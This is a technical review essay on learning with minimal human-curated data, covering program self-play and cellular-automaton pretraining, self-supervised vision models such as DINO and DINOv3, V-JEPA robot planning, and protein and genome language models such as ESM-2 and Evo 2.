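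Two baselines help show what self-play adds. Models trained on randomly typed programs improved much more slowly as computation increased, so access to every possible program isn't enough without some way of choosing among them. The other baseline used random grammars, which are sets of rules that build strings by replacing symbols with groups of other symbols. People have long used such grammars to describe the nested structure of language, so this baseline relies on a structure that people chose. Models trained on its output did better than self-play models on text and code, but considerably worse on images, music, audio and speech.

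### Tasks learned from examples

The learner can also learn a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Its inputs included sequences such as 0, 3, 4, 7, 0, 10, 5, 15, 0, 20, 6, where each zero is followed by two numbers and then their sum, so the correct next number is 26.

On this task, the model first predicted common bytes, then copied numbers it had just seen. After several confident mistakes, it spread its predictions widely. After about four examples it began to get the last four binary digits of the sum right, and by eight examples the first four as well. In the example above, the last four binary digits of 26 are 1010, and knowing them narrows the answer to 16 of the 256 possible bytes.

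With enough examples, the learner almost always succeeded at reversing strings, looking up values in a list of pairs, and tracking a stack, where the last item added is the first to come off. It also improved at finding the largest or smallest number in a list. The models trained on random programs showed little ability on these tasks, and those trained on grammars did well only at looking up values.

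No person gave the learner these tasks during training, but the generator may have written some of them itself, since a short program can print two random bytes followed by their sum. That would make the result less surprising as generalization, but the system would still have found useful exercises without a person choosing them.

### Universal structure and facts about the world

How can printing number sequences help a network predict speech? The researchers' answer separates two kinds of information. Universal structure, such as repetition, nesting and copying, occurs in many kinds of data. Contingent information is specific to one world or one source, like the spelling of English words or the capital of France. They treat the loss as a sum of four terms, a fixed floor and three that shrink as a resource grows:

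$$L = L_0 + a\,N^{-p} + b\,D_c^{-q} + d\,D_u^{-s},$$

where $N$ is the size of the model, $D_c$ is the amount of contingent information available and $D_u$ is the amount of universal structure. The other symbols on the right are constants. Self-play can increase only $D_u$. The contingent term stays where it is however long the programs run, because facts about a particular world have to come from that world.

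The distinction is sensible, but the formula is more an interpretation of the results than a test of the distinction. It predicts a power law because the researchers assume that self-play produces universal structure at a power-law rate, and they cannot measure $D_u$ independently. They also suggest, cautiously, that universal structure accounts for an important part of what models gain from more natural data.

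In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) argues that some patterns are more likely than others if we assume that a computational process produced the data, perhaps with some randomness. This assumption is very weak, since it covers any data that a computer could in principle simulate. It also answers a theorem in learning theory that seems to rule out universal structure. Averaged over every possible set of data, no predictor does better than any other, so whatever a model gains on some data it must lose on the rest. Under Bloem's assumption the theorem no longer applies, because real data isn't a sample from everything possible.

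*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* still relies on people to choose the reward, the programming language, the ten shortcuts and the design of both networks. The researchers also chose training settings, such as the learning rate, by checking which gave the lowest loss on samples of DNA and filtered web text. The models weren't trained on those samples, but the samples did influence which models the researchers reported. The largest models had fewer than 25 million weights and could read 4,096 bytes at a time. It is unknown whether the trend continues in larger models, and the researchers think continuing it may require a more expressive programming language.

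### Artificial data before text

Computation can't supply facts, so a more practical use for it is to prepare a model for training on natural data. The 24-million-weight model needed 320 million bytes of audio to finish training when it started from the self-play weights, compared with 496 million when it started from random weights. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. The advantage in loss had shrunk considerably by the end of training, so most of the benefit was speed. These figures don't count the self-play itself, on the grounds that one self-play run can serve many later training runs.

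Bloem had found something similar with a simpler source of data that doesn't adapt to the learner. He fed random characters to small recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. The networks had random, untrained weights, and the strings they produced were partly predictable. He passed some of those strings through more random networks to add structure. A transformer trained on about 20 million of the resulting strings predicted Wikipedia, a German book and computer code better than a simple predictor that counts which characters tend to follow which in the passage at hand.

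Bloem's model did no better than that simple predictor on most of his artificial tests. It couldn't solve one in which six random bits are followed by the same bits in reverse, while the self-play learner reversed strings almost perfectly. The two tests used different formats, but the contrast fits the view that adapting the programs to the learner helps. When Bloem then trained his model on Wikipedia or Linux source code, it converged about a million sequences sooner than a model that started from random weights, though both ended at about the same loss.

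In the largest experiment of this kind, *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on 164 million tokens generated by cellular automata, and then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. Each sequence records the successive states of a 12 × 12 grid in which each cell has one of ten states. A small network with random weights determines each cell's next state from its surroundings, and every sequence uses a different network. To predict what comes next, the language model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids.

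When models with three billion weights were trained on 98 billion tokens of educational web text, the prepared model reached the unprepared model's final level with 1.6 times fewer tokens. Its final perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between, was 6% lower. The artificial data made up less than 0.2% of its training data. Unlike in the smaller experiments, the gain in final accuracy didn't fade as training continued. This is the best evidence so far that this kind of preparation could matter at a practical scale.

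More surprisingly, the model prepared on cellular automata also did better than one prepared on 1.6 billion tokens of natural language, almost ten times as much data. Its perplexity was 5% lower. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model needs exposure to varied structure early on, and that the meaning of the text matters less at that stage.

Gains on reasoning tests were mostly small. With 32 attempts per problem, the prepared model solved 37.9% of school-level mathematics problems, up from 36.6%. With four attempts per task, it scored 36.5% on a mixed set of reasoning tasks, compared with 25.9% for an unprepared model. The improvement on a programming test was too small to distinguish from chance.

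Simpler procedures can also help. Lee and colleagues cite work by Shinnick and colleagues, who first trained language models on sequences from abstract algorithms and on strings of correctly nested brackets. Those models later learned some skills faster, including recalling items from long inputs. In Lee and colleagues' own comparison, nested brackets helped about as much as cellular automata on the programming test, probably because code also depends on matching opening and closing symbols. The brackets helped less with ordinary text.

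No person wrote the cellular-automaton data, but people selected it, so it counts as curated by the definition used here. Lee and colleagues kept only sequences that a standard file-compression program could not shrink by more than half, which removed the most repetitive ones. They also found that simpler automata worked better as preparation for code, and more complex ones for web text and mathematics, so someone who knows what the model is for can choose a suitable range of complexity. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to do all pretraining on artificial data, but their plan still ends with a small, curated collection of human text, from which the model would learn what words mean.

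## Images and video without labels

A network can't learn what a dog looks like from computation alone, so it needs pictures. People take nearly all of those pictures but label and sort very few of them. Vision is therefore a good place to test whether it matters that people select the data, separately from whether it matters that people make it.

In the usual experiment, a network first trains on unlabelled images. Researchers then freeze its weights and use labelled images to train a simple classifier on its output. The classifier's accuracy measures what the network learned without labels.

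### Two views of one photograph

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which trains a network to produce the same output for different pieces of a photograph. The program cuts two large crops from the image, each covering roughly half of it or more, and several small ones. It also shifts colours, blurs some crops and inverts the bright areas of others. One network, the student, receives every crop, while a second, the teacher, receives only the large ones. For example, given a small crop of a dog's ear, the student is trained to predict the teacher's output for a large crop showing most of the dog.

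Nobody defines the categories in this output. Each network gives an image $K$ scores, which a standard function called softmax converts into probabilities. For a large crop $x$ and another crop $x'$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_t^{(k)}\log P_s^{(k)},\qquad P_t=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{g_t(x)-c}{\tau_t}\right),\quad P_s=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{g_s(x')}{\tau_s}\right).$$

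Here $g_t$ and $g_s$ are the teacher's and student's scores, and $c$ is a running average of the teacher's scores over recent images. The temperatures $\tau_t$ and $\tau_s$ work like the temperature in AlphaGo Zero's search.

In an invented example with three scores, the teacher gives a large crop 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and its recent averages are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Subtracting the averages leaves 0.1, 0.2 and 0. With $\tau_t = 0.05$, the teacher's probabilities are 0.12, 0.87 and 0.02. The second score is more distinctive of this image than the first, which was the highest but is high for most images. If the student gives a small crop scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, then with $\tau_s = 0.1$ its probabilities are 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, and the loss is about 0.56. Gradient descent raises the student's second score.

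Gradient descent changes only the student. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's,

$$\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s,$$

where $\lambda$ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1, so the teacher changes slowly. Averaging over many versions of the student also makes it more accurate than the current one, and it stayed ahead throughout training.

The two networks could agree perfectly while ignoring the image, either by always favouring the same score or by always spreading their probabilities evenly. Subtracting the average prevents the first kind of collapse but encourages the second. A low teacher temperature does the opposite, because it exaggerates small differences between scores. When Caron and colleagues removed either step, training collapsed. When they replaced the slow teacher with a copy of the current student, accuracy on ImageNet, a set of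 labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, was 0.1%, the same as guessing.

With all three in place, a small DINO network reached 77.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 79.8% for the same design trained on labels. The two networks differed most in a skill that neither was trained for.

### Outlines that no one drew

DINO's networks are vision transformers, which divide an image into small square patches. To summarize the image, the network gives each patch an attention weight that controls how much the patch contributes. Caron and colleagues plotted these weights as maps and found that they followed the outlines of objects, including a small flag and partly hidden bushes.

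"Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers" compared the patches that made up 60% of each network's attention with outlines drawn by people. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area the two cover. DINO scored 45.9, the label-trained network 27.3, and a network with random weights 22.0. Each trained network's score comes from its best attention map, so someone still had to identify which map to use.

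An overlap of 45.9% means the outline is rough, but nothing in the training data or the loss marked where objects end. Training on labels does little to teach a network these boundaries, since grass may be enough to identify a cow. DINO has to match the ear to the rest of the dog, and representing the dog separately from the lawn probably helps.

DINO shows that a model can learn this skill without labels, but not that it can do so without human-selected images. The model was trained on ImageNet, about 1.28 million photographs that people had collected to illustrate chosen categories.

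### A billion random photographs

In *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild*, Goyal, Caron and colleagues (2021) removed most of this selection by training their model, SEER, on a billion random public images from Instagram. The team excluded images from the European Union but did not filter by hashtag or remove duplicates. SEER used an earlier method that also compares altered views of an image.

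After further training on ImageNet's labels, SEER reached 84.2% accuracy, about one percentage point more than the best model that had learned from ImageNet's own images without labels. With only 10% of the labelled images, it reached 77.9%, compared with 54.5% for a similar network that hadn't first been trained on Instagram images.

SEER clearly learned a lot from the Instagram images, but its headline result was measured after all its weights were trained on 1.28 million labelled examples, which could hide gaps in what it had learned before. A successor with ten billion weights scored 79.8% with its weights frozen. DINOv2, which has about a tenth as many weights and trained on selected images, scored 86.5%. The two models also used different methods, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of selecting images.

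In *Divide and Contrast*, Tian, Hénaff and van den Oord (2021) called the loss of quality from training on less curated images the "curation gap". They suspected that it arises because a few kinds of image are very common and most are rare.

### Retrieving images that resemble a chosen set

In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) tested selection directly. They started with 1.2 billion web images, along with several collections that people had already curated, including ImageNet and a set of landmarks. A network converted every image into a vector. For each image in the larger curated collections, the program typically retrieved the four most similar web images. For the smaller collections, it sampled from groups of similar web images. The resulting set had 142 million images.

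The team then trained the same large network for equal numbers of steps on the selected set, on 142 million random images from the same web pool, and on ImageNet-22k, a curated collection of 14 million:

| Test | Random, 142M | ImageNet-22k, 14M | Selected, 142M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories | 83.3 | 85.9 | 85.8 |
| Difficult ImageNet-type photographs | 59.4 | 73.5 | 73.9 |
| Plant and animal species (iNaturalist 2018) | 68.0 | 81.1 | 82.3 |
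| Landmarks in Oxford | 54.3 | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| Types of place | 67.2 | 67.0 | 67.6 |
| Labelling every pixel of a scene | 48.5 | 46.6 | 47.7 |

*Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of this family of methods, concludes from these results that the quality of the training data matters even more than its size. That fits the species test, where models trained on ten times as many random images did far worse than those trained on ImageNet-22k. But the models trained on random images did best at labelling every pixel and about as well as the others at recognising places. They were weak at making fine distinctions between things that people seldom photograph.

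Oquab and colleagues had discarded unsafe links, pornographic images and duplicates before choosing the "random" images, so the experiment compares light selection with heavy selection.

### Balancing a collection without a model to copy

Retrieval has a drawback as a test of learning because the reference collections resemble the benchmarks. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) criticizes this practice as "benchmark-centric" and warns that it may produce models that are fragile on other kinds of images.

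In *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024) tried to select images without reference to any test, by making the numbers of common and rare subjects more equal. They used k-means, an algorithm that places a fixed number of centres among the image vectors, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps. A single run tends to place many of the centres among the most common subjects. Vo and colleagues therefore ran it again on the centres, and again on the new centres, to spread them more evenly. They then sampled evenly from the resulting tree of groups. If a pool held a million photographs of dogs and a thousand of plungers, the numbers of each in the sample would be much closer.

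Balancing the raw pool raised accuracy from 82.8% to 84.7% on ImageNet and from 65.9% to 75.7% on iNaturalist species. The same procedure helped with satellite images and with text, where accuracy on one set of factual questions rose from 19.1% to 22.5%.

In a separate experiment, Vo and colleagues deliberately made ImageNet's class sizes uneven. When class size was inversely proportional to rank, so that the tenth largest class had a tenth as many images as the largest, accuracy dropped from 82.7% to 74.2%. When it was inversely proportional to the square of rank, accuracy dropped to 57.0%. The second result exaggerates the effect of imbalance itself, because the hundredth class then has one ten-thousandth as many images as the first, and the network trains on very few images from most classes.

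Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, combined both methods. From about 17 billion Instagram images, they selected 1,689 million by clustering and added others by retrieval. They also used ImageNet and other public collections directly, and gave ImageNet alone 10% of the training batches. Their shorter test runs separate the effects:

| Training images | ImageNet | Species (iNaturalist 2021) | Landmarks in Paris |
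|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 84.8 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Clustering only | 85.4 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Retrieval only | 86.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Full mixture | 87.2 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

Clustering, which doesn't use a benchmark as a reference, produced nearly all of the improvement on landmarks and about two-thirds of the improvement on species, so balancing the data is useful in itself. But on ImageNet, clustering added only 0.6 points while retrieval added 1.9, so some of the benefit of selection there probably comes from choosing images that resemble those in the test.

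These runs also don't settle whether more training would make up for using raw data. They lasted 200,000 steps, so if they used the same batches of 4,096 images as the main run, each network saw about 820 million images, less than 5% of the raw pool. A longer run would reach many more of the rare species but take much more computation. The experiments show that selecting images saves a lot of computation, but they don't show that the raw pool lacks the information.

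Clustering depends less on human choices than retrieval does, but it is not independent of them. Siméoni and colleagues used DINOv2 to measure how similar Instagram images were. DINOv2 had learned from images retrieved for their likeness to curated collections, and the network that retrieved them had trained on ImageNet-22k. People's decisions in assembling ImageNet therefore affected the selection of Instagram images through these two models.

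Training images are still usually heavily selected. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a model trained on 161 million images chosen from a pool of about two billion, with about five-sixths of the chosen images found by retrieval. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* describes lighter filtering. Its model trains less often on images that are easy to reconstruct, such as product photographs, and a filter for images with little variety of colour removes many pages of text.

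### Losing the outlines and recovering them

Larger models and longer training did not always improve the object outlines. Siméoni and colleagues used a standard algorithm to find objects from each network's patch vectors, without training on any outlines. It located an object correctly in 61.1% of images with the original DINO, but in only 55.6% with the much larger DINOv2. During DINOv3's training, ImageNet accuracy kept rising, but the network's ability to label individual patches began to fall after about 200,000 steps. Patch vectors had started to resemble those from unrelated parts of the image.

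Their remedy uses an earlier version of the model as a reference. Let each row of the matrix $X_S$ be the current network's vector for one patch, scaled to length one, and let $X_G$ hold the earlier version's vectors. The added loss is

$$L_{\text{Gram}}=\left\lVert X_S X_S^{\top}-X_G X_G^{\top}\right\rVert_F^2 .$$

Each entry of $X_S X_S^{\top}$ measures how similar two patches are, and the double bars add up the squared differences between the two tables of similarities. The vectors can keep changing as long as patches that were similar stay similar. Training this way repaired the patch vectors within about 10,000 steps, and DINOv3 reached 66.1% on the object-finding test.

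DINOv3 also did better than models trained on outlines people drew. With a simple classifier for each patch, it scored 55.9 at labelling scenes, compared with 53.0 for the best of those models. People supplied no outlines for its training, but they had to notice that the model's own outlines were fading and design the repair.

### Images without their captions

The main alternative to labels is the text that already accompanies images online. OpenAI's CLIP trains an image network and a text network to match pictures with their captions. Models that answer questions about pictures have usually relied on CLIP because networks trained on images alone did worse. A common explanation was that networks can learn meaning from captions that they can't learn from pixels.

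Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, pointed out that the two kinds of network had also been trained on different data. They trained both on the same two billion images but gave the captions only to CLIP. They then froze each image network, connected it to a language model, and trained the combination to answer questions. They tested each combination on 16 benchmarks, including some on charts and printed text.

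CLIP's scores mostly stopped improving beyond three billion weights, while the image-only networks kept improving. From five billion weights upward, the image-only networks could beat CLIP on average. Their weakest area was reading text and charts, but a seven-billion-weight network closed that gap after training on eight billion images, counting repeats of the same two billion. Captions therefore aren't necessary for learning visual features that a language model can use. The language model still supplied the words in the answers, which it had learned from text.

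The images came from MetaCLIP, a collection built to reproduce CLIP's training data. Vo and colleagues cite MetaCLIP as a case where labels, even weak ones, make it possible to limit the number of images per concept. Text was therefore used to help select the training images for the image-only networks, although the networks were not trained on the text itself. By the definition used here, the images were curated, although Siméoni and colleagues describe this work as scaling "without data curation".

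Fan and colleagues' results also show that the choice of training images affected performance. Networks trained only on ImageNet did worse and did not improve with size, while training on a higher share of images containing text improved chart reading. Generally useful networks did not always outline objects well. On Siméoni and colleagues' object-finding test, the seven-billion-weight network scored 26.1%, less than half the original DINO's score.

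### Predicting video without predicting pixels

A video shows what happens next, which provides a training signal that a photograph lacks. But predicting every pixel wastes effort on unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves, so predicting features instead helps, as it did for the curiosity-driven game-playing agents.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) introduced a video model from Meta that learns by predicting hidden regions of a video. It predicts the vectors that an image-processing network, the encoder, produces for those regions. The encoder can leave out unpredictable details, but it could also give every video the same vector, the same collapse problem as in DINO. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that models of this type resist collapse better than earlier ones but can still suffer from it.

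The encoder has 1.2 billion weights and was trained on over a million hours of internet video. According to *World Models* (2026), another survey, it recognised 77.3% of actions in a test that depends on motion. In a test of kitchen videos, the model's five best guesses included the right next action only 39.7% of the time, although this was a leading result. This second test is an imperfect measure of physical reasoning because a person's next action also depends on their intentions. Neither test measured whether the model could tell a possible event from an impossible one.

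For robot control, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a second network to predict how its vectors change when a robot arm moves. This needed 62 hours of recordings from DROID, a public collection of robot data. *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) describes how such a model plans. The program samples possible sequences of movements, predicts where each would lead, and scores each result by its distance from a goal,

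$$\text{cost}=\lVert \hat z_{\text{end}}-z_{\text{goal}}\rVert,$$

where $\hat z_{\text{end}}$ is the predicted vector and $z_{\text{goal}}$ is the encoder's vector for an image of the goal. As *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports, this worked on Franka arms without any data from those particular robots, and without a task reward.

The planner grasped and moved objects when people supplied the intermediate goals. To get around an obstacle, an arm may first have to move away from its target, and a planner that looks only a few steps ahead may reject that move because it increases the distance to the goal. Someone who supplies an image of the halfway point has solved part of the problem, which limits what the planning result establishes. The 62 hours of DROID data are unlabelled, but they still contain human guidance because people recorded them by operating the arms remotely.

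Two papers from October 2026 build on this approach. *H-JEPA* trains models to plan at several levels, and its robot tasks include ObstacleReach. *RoboJEPA* keeps a V-JEPA encoder frozen and enlarges only the network that predicts the effects of actions, to billions of weights, using data from several kinds of robot. It also measures how performance grows with the amount of demonstration data. Models can now learn to see largely without labels, but in this line of work they still need recordings of robots doing useful things to learn the effects of actions.

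### What photographers and researchers decide

Even a random sample of photographs doesn't represent the world evenly, because people choose what to photograph, usually place it near the middle, and decide which pictures to post. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022), which introduced SEER's larger successor, calls its random Instagram images "human-centric" and suggests that this is why further training improved results on animals so much. The tables above fit that explanation, since the raw pool did worst on species and landmarks.

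The photographer's choices also make DINO's training task reasonable. The method assumes that a small crop and a large crop of one picture show the same thing. This is often true of a portrait of a dog, but in a picture of a busy street, one small crop might show a dog and another a bus, and the student would have to give both the same description. Measuring how much this matters would require images that no one had framed. Training on a child's head-camera video, which a later section covers, comes closer to that.

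Researchers influence what the network learns by choosing how to alter the images. If they change the colours of two views and require the same output, they train the network to give little weight to colour when identifying an object. This is useful for recognising cars, but perhaps not for telling apart two birds that differ mainly in colour. Removing the small crops lowered DINO's accuracy from 72.8% to 67.9% when each image was classified by the labelled images most similar to it.

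Filling in hidden parts of an image requires fewer such decisions. MAE, a method that reconstructs hidden pixels, scored 49.4% on the same kind of test in Oquab and colleagues' comparison, while a much smaller DINO network scored 78.6%. Both were trained on ImageNet without labels. The methods differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that the researchers' decisions about which changes to ignore contributed a good deal to DINO's score. The gap was much smaller when a classifier was trained on labels to select useful features, with MAE at 76.6% and DINO at 79.2%.

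## Protein and DNA sequences

Mutation and natural selection produced the proteins in a bacterium, and people have only read and stored the sequences. Biologists can check what a model has learned from these sequences in the laboratory, by determining a protein's shape or by changing one part of it and measuring whether it still works.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, also called residues, which come in 20 common kinds. Most chains fold into a particular shape, which brings together residues that are far apart along the chain. A pair of residues that touch in this way is called a contact.

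### Guessing hidden residues

Protein models usually learn by masked prediction. A program hides some of the residues in a sequence $x$, and the network estimates what they were. If $M$ is the set of hidden positions and $x_{\setminus M}$ is the sequence without them, gradient descent reduces

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,M}\left[\sum_{i\in M} -\log p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus M})\right].$$

The loss doesn't mention shape, but knowing which positions touch can lower it. Take an invented family of 100 related proteins in which positions 12 and 80 touch. Each position holds either lysine, which has a positive charge, or glutamate, which has a negative one:

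| Position 12 | Position 80 | Proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Lysine | Glutamate | 45 |
| Glutamate | Lysine | 45 |
| Lysine | Lysine | 5 |
| Glutamate | Glutamate | 5 |

Opposite charges attract, which helps hold the fold together. If position 12 mutates from lysine to glutamate, its negative charge repels the one at position 80, and the protein may work less well. A second mutation that changes position 80 to lysine restores the attraction. Selection therefore favours proteins with both mutations over proteins with only one.

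When position 80 is hidden, a network that ignores position 12 can only guess between two equally likely amino acids, so its average loss is 1 bit. A network that uses position 12 can usually give the right amino acid a probability of 90%, which cuts the average loss to 0.47 bits. Gradient descent therefore strengthens the connection between the two positions.

Shared ancestry could produce the same table. If 45 of the proteins inherited the first pair from one ancestor and 45 inherited the second pair from another, the positions would vary together even if they never touched. A network could lower its loss by recognising the two branches of the family, so good predictions alone don't prove that it has learned about contacts.

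### Reading structure from the network

In *Biological structure and function emerge from scaling unsupervised learning to 250 million protein sequences*, Rives, Meier and colleagues (2021) trained networks on up to 86 billion amino acids. The best network in their main comparison narrowed each hidden amino acid to the equivalent of 8.5 equally likely options on average, compared with 17.2 for a method that counts short runs of amino acids. The network also learned to represent amino acids with similar chemistry by similar vectors, although the researchers gave it no information about chemistry.

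To look for contacts, the researchers froze each network and fitted a simple linear classifier to its vectors for pairs of residues. Labelled structures entered at this point, from a set of 15,297 proteins whose shapes were known. The test proteins had types of fold that the classifier hadn't seen. For a protein of length $L$, the score is the share of the $L$ most confident predictions that were correct, counting only pairs at least 24 positions apart:

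| Source of the prediction | Correct contacts |
|---|---|
| Network with random weights | 8.4% |
| Network trained on a low-diversity set | 22.0% |
| Same network design, high-diversity set | 36.3% |
| ESM-1b, a later version with better-tuned settings | 42.8% |
| CCMpred, a statistical method | 32.6% |

The random network's classifier used the same labels, so the labels explain little of ESM-1b's score. CCMpred also had the advantage of working from an alignment, a table that lines up many related proteins position by position. ESM-1b received one sequence at a time, so any information it used about related proteins had to be stored in its weights.

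*Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model* (Lin et al., 2023) introduced the next generation, ESM-2, in sizes from 8 million to 15 billion weights. ESM-2 was trained on about 65 million sequences, according to *GeoEPred*, a paper that uses the model to study bacterial proteins. A second program, ESMFold, turns ESM-2's output into the three-dimensional positions of atoms. *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research* describes ESMFold as less accurate than AlphaFold2, DeepMind's structure predictor, but 10 to 100 times faster.

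ESMFold is weaker evidence than ESM-2 about learning without labels. According to *Structural Modeling of Nanobodies*, it was trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and on about 13 million structures predicted by AlphaFold. AlphaFold had learned from known structures, so ESMFold relied on laboratory work both directly and through AlphaFold's predictions.

Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, found a way to get contacts from ESM-2 with no labelled structures at all. They change the residue at position $i$ to each amino acid $a$ in turn and record how the network's score $f$ for every amino acid $b$ at every other position $j$ changes:

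$$J_{ia,jb} = f_{jb}(x_{i\to a}) - f_{jb}(x).$$

In the invented family, putting glutamate at position 12 should raise the score for lysine at position 80. The square root of the sum of the squares of these changes for a pair of positions measures how strongly the two are linked. After a standard correction for background effects, the most strongly linked pairs are the predicted contacts.

On 1,431 proteins, 80% of the top $L/2$ predictions were correct, compared with 67% for a simple statistical model fitted to alignments. A classifier trained on labelled contacts reached 87%. ESM-2 had therefore learned most of the contact information that can be extracted from it without training on structures. However, the test favoured well-studied families, because every test protein had more than 1,000 known relatives.

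### Motif statistics or the physics of folding

Some researchers wondered whether ESM-2 had learned the physics of folding, since it works from one sequence and a protein in water also folds without any information about its relatives. Zhang and colleagues argue that it hasn't, partly because ESM-2 predicts a protein's structure better when its training data contains more of that protein's relatives. If the model had learned the physics, its accuracy shouldn't depend on how many relatives it had seen.

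They also tested 18 shortened versions of proteins, which cells can make by leaving out parts of a gene's message. Each version lacked part of a folded region. One was human myoglobin without two of its helices. In the complete protein, those helices cover a cleft lined with water-repelling residues. Without them, the rest of the chain would probably unfold or take another shape, but ESMFold predicted almost the same shape as in the complete protein, with the cleft exposed. On average, the predicted atom positions were within 0.81 ångströms of those in the complete protein, less than the width of an atom.

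AlphaFold2 made the same mistake despite training on labelled structures. Zhang and colleagues had no laboratory structures for the shortened proteins, so their argument relies on the predicted shapes being physically implausible. The databases may be part of the cause, because natural selection removes many proteins that fail to fold, which leaves few examples of failure for a model to learn from.

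If ESM-2 doesn't use physics, it might identify a protein's family and retrieve that family's contacts, or it might store smaller patterns, called motifs, and which pairs of them touch. To test this, Zhang and colleagues hid an entire protein except for two touching segments of 11 residues each. They then revealed more residues, either next to the segments or scattered at random. Both kinds of added residue should help ESM-2 predict the contacts if it identifies families, but if it uses motifs, its predictions should depend on the residues next to the segments.

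Neighbouring residues were about three times as effective for segments close together along the chain, and about 2.5 times as effective for more distant ones. Contacts were often recovered suddenly. In one starch-binding protein, ESM-2 predicted none of the contacts between two helices when 13 neighbours were revealed on each segment's outer side, but all of them when 14 were revealed.

This is good evidence that ESM-2 doesn't need the whole fold as input. It doesn't rule out that ESM-2 stores whole folds, because a continuous stretch of residues might be enough to identify the family. A rough calculation also favours motifs. A statistical model of every pair of positions in 20,000 protein families would take about 261 billion numbers to store, while a model of only the pairs that touch would take about 4 billion. ESM-2's improvement tapers off at around 3 billion weights, close to the smaller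 figure. The match could easily be a coincidence, since the calculation relies on round guesses about protein length and the number of contacts.

This objection does not refute the finding that ESM-2 learned contacts from unlabelled sequences. The model learned statistical regularities that physics and selection left in the sequences, and these hold best for proteins similar to those in the databases. *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* sets a similar limit on claims about ancestry, arguing that predicting which residues are likely in a given context is different from working out how a set of proteins evolved from one another.

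### Evo 2 and the whole genome

Protein models can't assess changes to most human DNA, because it doesn't code for proteins. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California and its partners, reads DNA directly and learns to predict the next base (one of DNA's four chemical letters). *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (a preprint by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) describes a version with 7 billion weights trained on 2.4 trillion bases and one with 40 billion trained on 9.3 trillion. Evo 2 can take in a million bases at once.

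The researchers score a mutation by how much less likely it makes the sequence,

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{mutated}) - \log p(\text{original}).$$

A strongly negative score means the mutation breaks a pattern that evolution usually keeps. Evo 2 gave such scores to changes in the three bases that mark the start of a gene. Within genes, the scores rose and fell in a three-base cycle, because three bases specify each amino acid and a change to the third often has no effect. Evo 2 had also learned that organisms mark the end of a gene differently. The bases TGA mean "stop" in most species but not in mycoplasma bacteria, while in some single-celled organisms called ciliates, TGA is the only stop signal. Evo 2 needed 4,000 to 8,000 surrounding bases to apply the ciliate rule. The DNA results from program-only pretraining required much less specific knowledge.

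Evo 2's scores also correlated with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect bacterial and human proteins. On a collection of human mutations that clinicians had classified as harmful or harmless, it outperformed every other model tested, both on mutations outside protein-coding regions and on insertions and deletions within them. But on single-base changes within those regions, the larger Evo 2 came fourth, behind models including ESM-1b, which has about one-sixtieth as many weights.

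*Beyond the Black Box* independently tested the smaller Evo 2 on a single disease gene, with less favourable results. Given one harmful and one harmless mutation, the model rated the harmful one as more disruptive about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 13 of the 309 mutations were harmless, so the estimate is rough. On 39 mutations that several predictors could all score, Evo 2 ranked such pairs correctly 71% of the time and AlphaMissense, a specialised predictor, 94%.

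Evo 2 can also generate DNA sequences. Given part of the human mitochondrial genome, it produced sequences that annotation software found to contain the right numbers of genes, but this doesn't establish that they would work in a cell. The published version of the paper, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), reports that a narrower task was successfully tested in the laboratory: designing DNA so that chosen stretches are open to other molecules. That success depended partly on other predictive models, which guided Evo 2's output.

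### Biological features inside Evo 2

The Arc team and the AI company Goodfire looked for biological concepts inside Evo 2 with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes how they trained it on activity from one of Evo 2's middle layers. Neither network was trained with biological labels. The researchers then used known annotations to find which features matched which concepts.

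Some features became active at the boundaries of exons, the parts of a gene that remain after the cell cuts out the rest. Others matched helices and sheets, the common local shapes in proteins, even though Evo 2 was never trained directly on protein sequences. The exon features also worked on the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. This is a modest test of generalization, because mammoth genes closely resemble those of living mammals.

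One feature in Evo 2 responded to prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA. It also responded to the fragments of viral DNA that bacteria store for immune defence, even after the researchers scrambled them. Its response must therefore have depended at least partly on the surrounding DNA, rather than on memorized sequences from particular viruses.

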